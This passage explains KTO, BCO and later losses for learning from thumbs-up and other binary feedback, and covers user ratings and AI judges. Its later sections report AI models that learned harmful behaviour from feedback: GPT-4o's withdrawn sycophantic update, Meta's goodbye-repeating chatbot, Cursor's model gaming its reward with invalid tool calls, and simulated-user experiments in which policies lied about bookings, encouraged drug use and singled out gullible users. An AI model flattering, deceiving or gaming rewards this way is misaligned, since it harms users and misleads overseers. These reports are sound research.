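Ethayarajh and colleagues find that the learning rate matters more than any other setting, and that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. They attribute this to KTO's rewards being smaller after subtracting the reference point. Hugging Face advises staying between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ even for small datasets, and making more passes over the data instead of raising the rate. Starting at 10⁻⁶ and trying a higher rate if the implicit rewards barely change would fit both recommendations. The number of responses processed together also matters because the reference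 point is calculated from that group alone, so a large total batch doesn't help if the software processes it two responses at a time.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a beta of 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have been through SFT, and 0.1 to 1 for smaller models trained with KTO without SFT first.

Training can work with only one kind of label. KTO gave results similar to SFT when trained on good responses alone. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully on bad responses alone, and recommends a conservative learning rate in that case.

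### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues began with the same seven Pythia and Llama models. They split each preference pair into one response labeled good and one labeled bad, so KTO trained on the same text as DPO but without information about which responses were paired. After SFT, the two methods did about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

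For the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, KTO without SFT was competitive with KTO after SFT. DPO without SFT made responses much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. Later results on newer models suggest that skipping SFT is more of a trade-off. Without the extra SFT stage, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored higher on AlpacaEval (16.6% versus 13.0%) but lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (20.4% versus 32.4%). The two runs used different values of beta, so SFT may not account for the whole difference.

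To check that KTO wasn't benefiting from paired data, the researchers removed up to 90% of the good responses when training Llama 7B. That left one good response for every ten bad ones, and they raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the data. This is good evidence that KTO can handle imbalanced data, but DPO was a weak baseline here because preference training had added almost nothing to SFT at that model size.

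In another test, they kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers. GPT-4 compared the trained Mistral 7B models' responses with those in the dataset:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| DPO on pairs | 60.0% |
| KTO on all responses | 65.2% |
| KTO on one response per prompt | 63.1% |

The last run used 72% less data. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so it is safer to say that KTO with one response per prompt matched DPO than that it beat it. Human judges saw a larger difference between the full KTO model and DPO. They preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and preferred DPO's responses to the dataset's 62.1% of the time, with 214 comparisons for each model.

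The most striking result came from Zephyr, a Mistral model that had already been through SFT. The researchers trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, and then changed parts of KTO one at a time:

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
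| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO, logarithmic loss | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO, straight line instead of a curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO, no reference model, λ_D at 1.75 | 47.5% | 51.6% |

Replacing DPO with KTO raised the mathematics score by 13.5 points. The general knowledge score hardly changed, from 58.2% to 58.6%, and the score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 36.5 to 31.2. All the mathematics scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 problems. If the test was that size, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. KTO's lead over DPO would then be too large to attribute to chance, but the 4-point loss from fixing the reference point at zero could be due to chance.

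The shape of the curve mattered most. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, as in DPO, removed most of KTO's advantage. With a straight line, no response ever counts as good or bad enough, and reasoning performance collapsed. The version without a reference model saves memory, but its scores depended more on the choice of weights. It still beat ORPO, which scored 36.5% and 47.5% on the tests in the two columns.

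Standard KTO was also sensitive to its weights. The split data had equal numbers of good and bad labels, so the rule allows a λ_D of up to 1.5. Yet raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 cut the reasoning score from 52.6% to 45.4%. A ratio of 1 worked best on an imbalanced version of UltraFeedback, while 4:3 worked best on the researchers' other datasets. A ratio of 1 is therefore a reasonable default.

Apart from Qwen2.5, all these models date from 2023 or earlier. In the comparisons with DPO, every method used the same learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what the researchers now recommend for KTO. Later comparisons are less favourable to losses on single labels.

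### Hard examples, noise and underfitting

Ethayarajh and colleagues needed to explain why KTO could match DPO while using less information. Part of their explanation comes from the gradient. The weight on a response's update is

β × λ × σ(βd) × (1 − σ(βd))

where d is its log-ratio minus the reference point. The middle column below gives this weight for a good response, with λ at 1 and the leading factor of beta left out. The last column gives the weight under the logarithmic loss:

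| Distance d, at β = 0.1 | KTO | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −50 nats | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 nats | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +20 nats | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| +50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gradients of both losses nearly vanish when a good response scores far above the reference point. When a good response scores far below it, the gradient of BCO's logarithmic loss is largest, while KTO's is close to zero.

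KTO learns little from a response labelled good that is far below the reference point, which helps if the label is wrong. Suppose a user pressed thumbs-up by accident on a rude reply. Training on thousands of correctly labelled examples makes rude replies much less likely, so this one ends up far below the reference point and the mistaken label has little effect. But a correct, unusual answer to a difficult question can also end up far below it, and KTO will learn little from that too, which causes underfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest reducing this with a lower beta and more passes over the data. At a beta of 0.01, a response 50 nats below the reference point still gets a weight of 0.235, close to the maximum.

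However, KTO can't identify wrong labels at the start of training, because every log-ratio is zero and every example has the same weight apart from λ. A wrong label loses influence only after the other data has moved the response's log-ratio in the opposite direction, which never happens if the same mistake runs through much of the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that DPO should work better on clean, consistent pairs and KTO on noisy ones. They did not test this by varying the share of wrong labels, so noise resistance is a plausible but not yet demonstrated explanation for their results.

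The KTO paper also proves that a policy can predict people's choices as well as possible without giving them the most value. This is because adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt doesn't affect DPO, but it does move those responses along the value curve. The proof doesn't establish whether KTO's value curve measures anything people care about.

### When annotators contradict one another

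Another theorem concerns a prompt with two responses, A and B, where a majority p of annotators prefers A and the rest prefer B. The policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

The best DPO policy can favor the response that most annotators reject if the reference model makes that response likely enough. In the bread example, the reference model gave A a log-probability of −42 nats and B −38, which makes B about 55 times as likely. If 60% of annotators prefer A and beta is 0.1, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so A gets 51% of the probability that the two share. If only 55% prefer A, the factor drops to 7.4, and the best DPO policy produces B about seven times as often as A.

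For KTO, each comparison becomes a good label for the winner and a bad one for the loser. With equal weights, the total loss for the prompt is

λ × (1 − (2p − 1) × σ(u_A) + (2p − 1) × σ(u_B))

where u is beta times the distance from the reference point. As long as p is above one half, raising A and lowering B always reduces this loss. The best KTO policy therefore always produces A, whatever the reference model favoured.

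The theorem requires equal weights and describes the end point of unlimited training on one prompt. For balanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule permits setting λ_D to 1.5 and λ_U to 1. With these weights, a majority of 55% no longer pushes B down, because the minority's good labels outweigh the majority's bad ones, and training raises both responses. At 60%, the upward and downward pushes on B cancel exactly.

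Always following the majority is also not obviously desirable. If 45% of people want a short explanation and 55% want a long one, the best KTO policy never gives a short one, while DPO would keep some of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that majority rule conflicts with many theories of fairness. Azar and colleagues criticised DPO for leading to a policy that puts all its probability on one response, regardless of beta. KTO leads to such a policy even when annotators disagree.

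### BCO: feedback as a classification problem

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from a more familiar task, binary classification, which here means sorting responses into good and bad. If the classifier's score is the implicit reward r, the standard classification loss is −log σ(r) for a good response and −log σ(−r) for a bad one.

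They prove that for a preference pair, the sum of these two losses is always greater than the DPO loss. The reason is a short piece of algebra:

(1 + exp(−r_good)) × (1 + exp(r_bad)) = 1 + exp(r_bad − r_good) + exp(−r_good) + exp(r_bad)

The logarithm of the left side is the classification loss, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. Lowering the classification loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The last two terms are the error. Subtracting the same number δ from both rewards can shrink this error without changing the DPO loss. The error is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards.

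With unpaired labels, BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average reward of good responses and the average reward of bad ones, and keeps a moving average of it during training:

good response: −log σ(r − δ)

bad response: −log σ(δ − r)

In the intended outcome, the bread responses have rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, with a midpoint of −0.05. Each response then has a loss of 0.576. The total of 1.152 is quite a loose upper bound on the DPO loss, which is 0.474, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the bound doesn't always lower the DPO loss by as much.

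In the displaced outcome, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.7 and the midpoint is −0.45, so the total is again 1.152. If these two responses were the whole dataset, BCO would amount to DPO with half the beta and would also fail to detect displacement. In a large dataset, δ reflects all the responses, so BCO can detect when a good response's reward falls more than the others, but not when all the rewards fall by the same amount.

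Jung and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. When a policy moves away from the reference model, the average log-ratio of the responses in the dataset normally drops below zero, but KTO's reference point can't go below zero. In their run with Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to zero early in training, and the KTO policy stayed much closer to the reference model than the BCO and DPO policies did. BCO also uses the logarithmic loss, so hard examples that would have little effect under KTO continue to influence training.

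### How well BCO works

Jung and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets of preference pairs, KTO usually did worse than DPO, and BCO did about as well as DPO. When the midpoint δ was fixed at zero, BCO's classification loss did about as well as KTO, so much of BCO's gain came from letting the midpoint move.

They also used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators rated responses for helpfulness. A score of 4, the highest, became a good label and anything lower a bad one, which made 39% of the 14,442 labels good. For DPO, the response with the higher score in each pair was the chosen one. BCO beat DPO on all four base models, while KTO beat it only on the two smaller ones. These are the results on standard chat benchmarks for models that had already been through instruction training:

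| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 26.0% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 47.8% |
| IPO | 30.3% | 20.4% | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| KTO | 23.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% | 47.8% |
| BCO | 28.6% | 31.4% | 30.5% | 50.6% |

The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for response length. The Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so BCO's lead over DPO there could be due to chance. Training Qwen with BCO slightly lowered its AlpacaEval score.

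The comparison is probably unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or, on HelpSteer2, 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is between a tenth and a twenty-fifth of the rate its creators recommend. A low rate would also keep the policy close to the reference model, so the zero minimum may not be the only reason the policy moved so little. Jung and colleagues' SFT stage used the chosen responses from the same data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the reference point to fall to zero in that case. On HelpSteer2, the appendix by Jung and colleagues gives the higher weight, 1.58, to the bad responses, although these were already the majority. Unless that is a misprint, the ratio that should lie between 1 and 1.5 was 0.4.

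Longer responses may explain some of BCO's lead in the other tests. On one of the paired datasets, where GPT-4o was the judge, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's responses averaged 417 tokens after BCO, 387 after DPO and 323 after KTO. Jung and colleagues themselves observe that win rates rose roughly in line with length.

The two papers also report conflicting results for the logarithmic loss. Switching KTO to this loss lowered its mathematics score by 11 points in one study, while a method built on the loss did better than KTO in chat in the other. Both studies used low learning rates, so learning rates can't explain the difference. The moving midpoint might explain it, or the choice of tests might, since a method can do well in chat and badly in mathematics, as SimPO did. BCO is worth trying when KTO barely changes the policy at a suitable learning rate.

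### Later losses for unpaired labels

Several groups have since proposed other losses for the same data. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced direct reward optimisation, a Google DeepMind method that trains on single responses with feedback such as a thumbs-up. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) developed one loss that accepts pairs, binary labels or numerical scores. It is designed to stop training from lowering the probability of good and bad example responses alike.

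KTO leaves out prospect theory's weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that PPO's clipping happens to resemble this distortion, and they build a similar one into DPO, KTO and GRPO. With offline data, the modified methods matched versions trained on fresh responses and ran up to six times faster.

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) treats the good and bad responses as samples from two distributions and trains the policy to match the good one, without assuming anything about how people form preferences. If 60% of the good responses to a prompt are long and 40% are short, the ideal policy keeps that mixture, whereas KTO's would drift to all long or all short responses. The method estimates the bad distribution's probability for a response divided by the good distribution's. This ratio becomes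 enormous for text that never appears among good responses, which makes training unstable. A mathematical fix stabilizes training but removes the guarantee that the policy will converge to the good distribution as labels accumulate.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, avoid the problem by comparing the good distribution with a mixture of both. They assume that the reference model is this mixture and that a share α of its responses is good. With T as the log-ratio, the losses are

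good response: (1 + α) × log(1 + exp(T)) − T

bad response: (1 − α) × log(1 + exp(T))

Training raises the probability of a good response only until it is 1/α times the probability under the reference model. With α at 0.1, the limit is ten times the reference probability, or a log-ratio of 2.3. In the bread example, the upward push on response A has a weight of 0.03 in the intended outcome, where A is nearly at the limit, and 0.87 in the displaced one. KTO's weights at a beta of 0.1 are almost equal in the two cases, so this loss does far more than KTO to restore the probability of a good response after it has fallen.

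Takahashi and colleagues report that the method works well on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Its weak point is that it assumes α is the same for every prompt, though a model will usually produce a much larger share of good responses to easy questions than to hard ones.

KTO has also been applied to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. This makes the exact probability of a response hard to compute. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates it from 4 or 8 random samples per response and applies KTO to the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA. The learning rates were 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, in line with Hugging Face's advice.

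### When a bad label only means "someone else's"

KTO and BCO both assume that the responses labelled bad really are bad. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, show what can happen when they aren't. They wanted a model to write like a particular user, so they labelled that user's past writing good and other people's writing bad. They measured how many words the output shared with what the user had really written, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

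| Task | SFT on the user's writing | KTO | BCO | Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Titles of academic papers | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than SFT on these tasks and on the other two in the study. Training a model to lower the probability of other people's headlines also lowers the probability of the features that all good headlines share.

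Ma and colleagues' correction starts from BCO. It estimates how much of the loss on other people's writing comes from features that the user shares, and subtracts that part:

loss = good loss on the user's writing + max(0, bad loss on others' writing − α × bad loss on the user's writing) / (1 − α)

Here α is the estimated overlap between the user and everyone else, and the "bad loss" is the loss a response would have if its label were bad. A higher α worked best when the other writers closely resembled the user.

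They also changed how BCO calculates its midpoint. Averaging rewards over a mixed batch shifts the midpoint towards the rewards of the more common label. When there was only a little of the user's own writing and 1.5 times as many examples from other people, the corrected loss with this ordinary midpoint did worse than SFT. Keeping a separate moving average for each label and using the point halfway between them largely fixed the problem.

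## Ratings from users of deployed products

Binary labels often come from people using a product. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's response costs the developer nothing and is about something the user really wanted, whereas a paid annotator usually follows the developer's guidelines. But users rate responses for their own reasons, and most never rate anything.

### What the signals record

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale in the fridge. The product can log several reactions, and each has more than one explanation:

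| What the user does | Obvious reading | Other possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The response was good or bad | The user liked or disliked the tone, or was rating the whole conversation |
| Adds a heart | The response was very good | The user was saying thanks or goodbye |
| Asks for another response | The first one was bad | The user wanted several versions to choose from |
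| Writes "that's wrong" | The response contained an error | The user is mistaken |
| Keeps the text or code | It was useful | The user didn't check it |

When a user retries a prompt and keeps the second response, the two responses can form something close to a preference pair. Other user signals usually apply to a single response, so they suit KTO, BCO or a classifier better than DPO.

Explicit reactions are very rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart. They describe what users were doing when they reacted, but not who those users were. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a conversation.

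Rare reactions, such as hearts, can mislead even when they are all sincere. Suppose a plain response satisfies 90% of users, and 0.1% of those leave a heart. An effusive response delights only 10% of users, but 2% of those leave a heart. The effusive response gets hearts from 0.2% of all users and the plain one from 0.09%, so a model trained on hearts would learn to be effusive.

Written feedback is often too vague to help. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which just under 4% contained feedback, some of it as short as "wrong". In the paper's own study, 20 people gave more frequent and more useful feedback through an interface designed to help them express it than through ordinary ChatGPT, so the shortage is partly due to interface design.

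### Feedback hidden in conversations

Many users who never press a rating button still react to a response in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their transcripts, and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users mostly came to test models. They counted complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. By that definition, more than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

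*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition and had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. The model labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative, while Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as positive because they treat it as a sign of engagement. "Can you say more about the starch?" could therefore be negative under one definition and positive under the other.

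Automatic detection adds more noise. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. Some of the praise was also misplaced, because users in the LMSYS data often praised a model for going along with attempts to bypass its safety training.

The researchers then used the feedback to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One method was KTO, with praised responses labelled good and criticised ones bad. The others were SFT on new responses from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. These are the results with WildChat data, on the short questions of MT-Bench and the longer, harder ones of WildBench:

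| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on users' praise and criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| SFT, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| SFT, prompts whose first response drew criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the criticism shown to GPT-4o-mini | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

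KTO helped the weaker Mistral model and did almost nothing for Vicuna. The SFT runs had a stronger teacher, so they don't show that SFT is the better way to use ratings. Of the three SFT runs, the one trained on responses written with the user's criticism in view had the best MT-Bench scores but the worst WildBench scores, so using the content of a complaint can hurt as well as help. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow clear, detailed instructions less closely.

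Peng and colleagues got better results by training a reward model on the feedback first. They sorted follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction, discarded the neutral level and kept about 186,000 responses with levels from 1 to 4. Their model estimates the probabilities that a response's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the response's score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores are meant to be comparable across prompts.

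The 8-billion-parameter version beat only one of eight conventional reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, but it beat all eight by at least about 7 points on a harder test in which the worse response has the more appealing style. Its base model, Qwen3, is newer than theirs, which may account for some of that lead. Training on the same amount of data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

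Using the reward model to choose DPO pairs from the policy's latest responses raised Llama 3.1 8B's Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 63.5. The score was 55.4 with pairs sampled before training, so the gain depended on using the latest responses.

Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. To correct for these complaints, Peng and colleagues had a language model check the negative labels, and it changed 572 of them, about 0.3% of the final dataset. The 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on test pairs where refusing was right, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where helping was right. The correction was worth making, but it left the reward model with a bias towards refusals, though a smaller one than its earlier bias against them.

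### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained a policy on heart reactions and tested it with real users. To choose a signal, they checked which reactions were associated with people still using Meta AI in their second week. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot probably both leave more hearts and come back more often.

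The team then trained a reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict whether a response would get a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. The loss was the standard classification loss that BCO also starts from, with a heart as the good label and no heart as the bad one. A bad label meant only that nobody had reacted, so many of the responses labelled bad were good. The team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, since at the natural rate only about a thousand of the million would have had one.

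In pairs where only one response had a heart, the reward model scored that response higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions, measured on 10,000 fixed prompts, had a correlation of 0.95 with those versions' heart rates. But it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it penalised valid refusals. Filtering the data with a small safety classifier barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

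They trained Llama 3 70B with three rewards, each on its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting models:

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, against the first model | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
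| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Out of a million prompts for each model, the three models received roughly 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts, which are gains of about 10% and 28% over the first. The larger gain is statistically clear. The smaller one has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats each prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

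Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The 0.25-point gap in score between the first and last models suggests that annotators would prefer the first model's response about 56% of the time.

The responses became more cheerful without becoming longer. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept writing.

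This is overoptimisation against a reward that real users supplied. Limiting the weight on hearts to 0.1 prevented the repeated goodbyes and preserved most of the helpfulness score, but it also removed about two thirds of the gain in hearts. The researchers also suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test this.

### Reward models from binary labels and from pairs

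Before relying on hearts, Han and colleagues checked whether a reward model trained on labels for individual responses could rank two responses to the same prompt. They kept one response at random from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 otherwise.

The usual Bradley-Terry loss on full pairs gave the most accurate reward model. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate on held-out comparisons, even though it was trained on just one response from each pair. The gap became marginal above 100,000 training samples.

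The test was easier than learning from real users, though. The researchers kept one response from each pair at random, so every prompt was equally likely to come with a 1 or a 0, and the classifier couldn't predict the label from the prompt alone. With real hearts, a message such as "thank you, goodnight" makes a heart more likely whatever the chatbot replies. A classifier can then predict hearts well by recognising grateful users, which doesn't help it choose between two responses. The experiment supports using clean binary labels when pairs aren't available, but it can't show how much less accurate a classifier trained on real user ratings would be.

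### Approval and flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a more serious problem than unnecessary goodbyes. Users can reward it without meaning to, because they usually rate a response before they know how its advice turned out. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises a weak business plan, and the rating stays in the data even if the user loses money on the plan a year later.

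In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift.

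Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a candid response 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. At a weight of 0.3, the new signal adds 0.18 to the flattering response's relative score, so the candid response still scores 0.12 higher overall. Adding a second signal with the same score gap and weight raises the combined contribution to 0.36, and the flattering response then scores 0.06 higher.

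OpenAI's pre-release checks had looked good, and users in a small live test liked the model. That test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

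OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when live tests look good. A shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These responses are sensible, but OpenAI published both posts within days of the withdrawal, before it had results to report. It also didn't publish the weight on the thumbs reward or a test without that reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from ratings.

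Evidence from another company suggests that the problem isn't limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes preferred the riskier response, so adding such a model to user ratings won't reliably cancel the effect.

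Another approach is to base the reward on what users do with a response. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the code-editor company Cursor trains its coding model on signals from live use and can release a new version every five hours. In live tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

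Flattery is less effective at raising these signals, but the model found other ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed this when monitoring showed the editing rate falling, and changed the reward.

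### Experiments with simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested how far training on user feedback could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. The study used simulated users, partly because exposing real people to these models would have raised ethical problems. The main model it trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

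In each round, the policy talked with simulated users, and another language model playing the user rated its responses from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations gave ten of each. The team ran one pass of KTO on these and repeated the cycle with the updated policy. There were four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful habits, and the policy learned to encourage drug use or violence.
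- When a booking tool failed, the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Users who were unsure about a risky action got advice that left out the dangers.
- On political questions, the policy learned to agree with even extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In most of these runs, every simulated user rewarded it. Because this is unrealistic, the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy setting. The policy learned to identify them from their background descriptions, even when these didn't label them gullible, and behaved harmfully only towards them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response.

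Two of the obvious remedies did poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the policy switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

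Testing before release can also fail. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no difference when only 2% of users were exploitable. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect responses to the kinds of prompts used in training, including prompts from unusual users. A general test of flattery might have caught the GPT-4o update, which flattered users widely, but it would probably miss a model that flatters only 2% of users.

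The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the booking tool always failed, some harmful choices were designed to lead to pleasant outcomes, and every response was rated, whereas real users rate far fewer. It does show that a model trained with KTO can learn to find and exploit a small group of users if their ratings reward it.

### Adapting to one person

Training can also aim to make a model treat users differently, but one person's ratings are usually too few for this. At the rate of hearts on Meta AI, a user would give about one heart per thousand responses. Ma and colleagues, whose corrected version of BCO came up in the previous section, instead use only what the user and other people have already written.

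The method did slightly better than a DPO-based method that generates its own rejected responses, with a word overlap 0.018 higher on reviews and 0.010 higher on headlines. It gained most when the other writers were very unlike the user. It also needed a fair amount of the user's own text. When it used less than about half of the user's available history, adding more of other people's writing than the user's gave worse results than using equal amounts.

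Word overlap measures how closely the model imitates someone, not whether that person finds its responses useful. The method also requires storing many users' raw writing in one place, so it can't run where privacy rules keep that text on each person's device.

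## Preference labels produced by AI models

Users rate only a tiny share of the responses they see, and paid annotators are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often have a language model, called the judge, compare or grade responses instead. Its labels have the same form as human labels, so they work with any of the losses described so far.

### How a judge produces a label

The judge model is given a prompt, two responses and written criteria, and is asked to name the better response, "1" or "2". In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took the judge's probabilities for those two tokens and rescaled them to sum to one. They then swapped the order of the responses, asked again and averaged the two results.

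Suppose the judge gives response A on stale bread a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The average is 0.625. A reward model can train on this number directly, with the loss

loss = −0.625 × log σ(gap) − 0.375 × log σ(−gap)

which is lowest when A's score is 0.51 above B's. DPO datasets usually round the result to an ordinary preference pair, with A chosen and B rejected, which hides how close the decision was.

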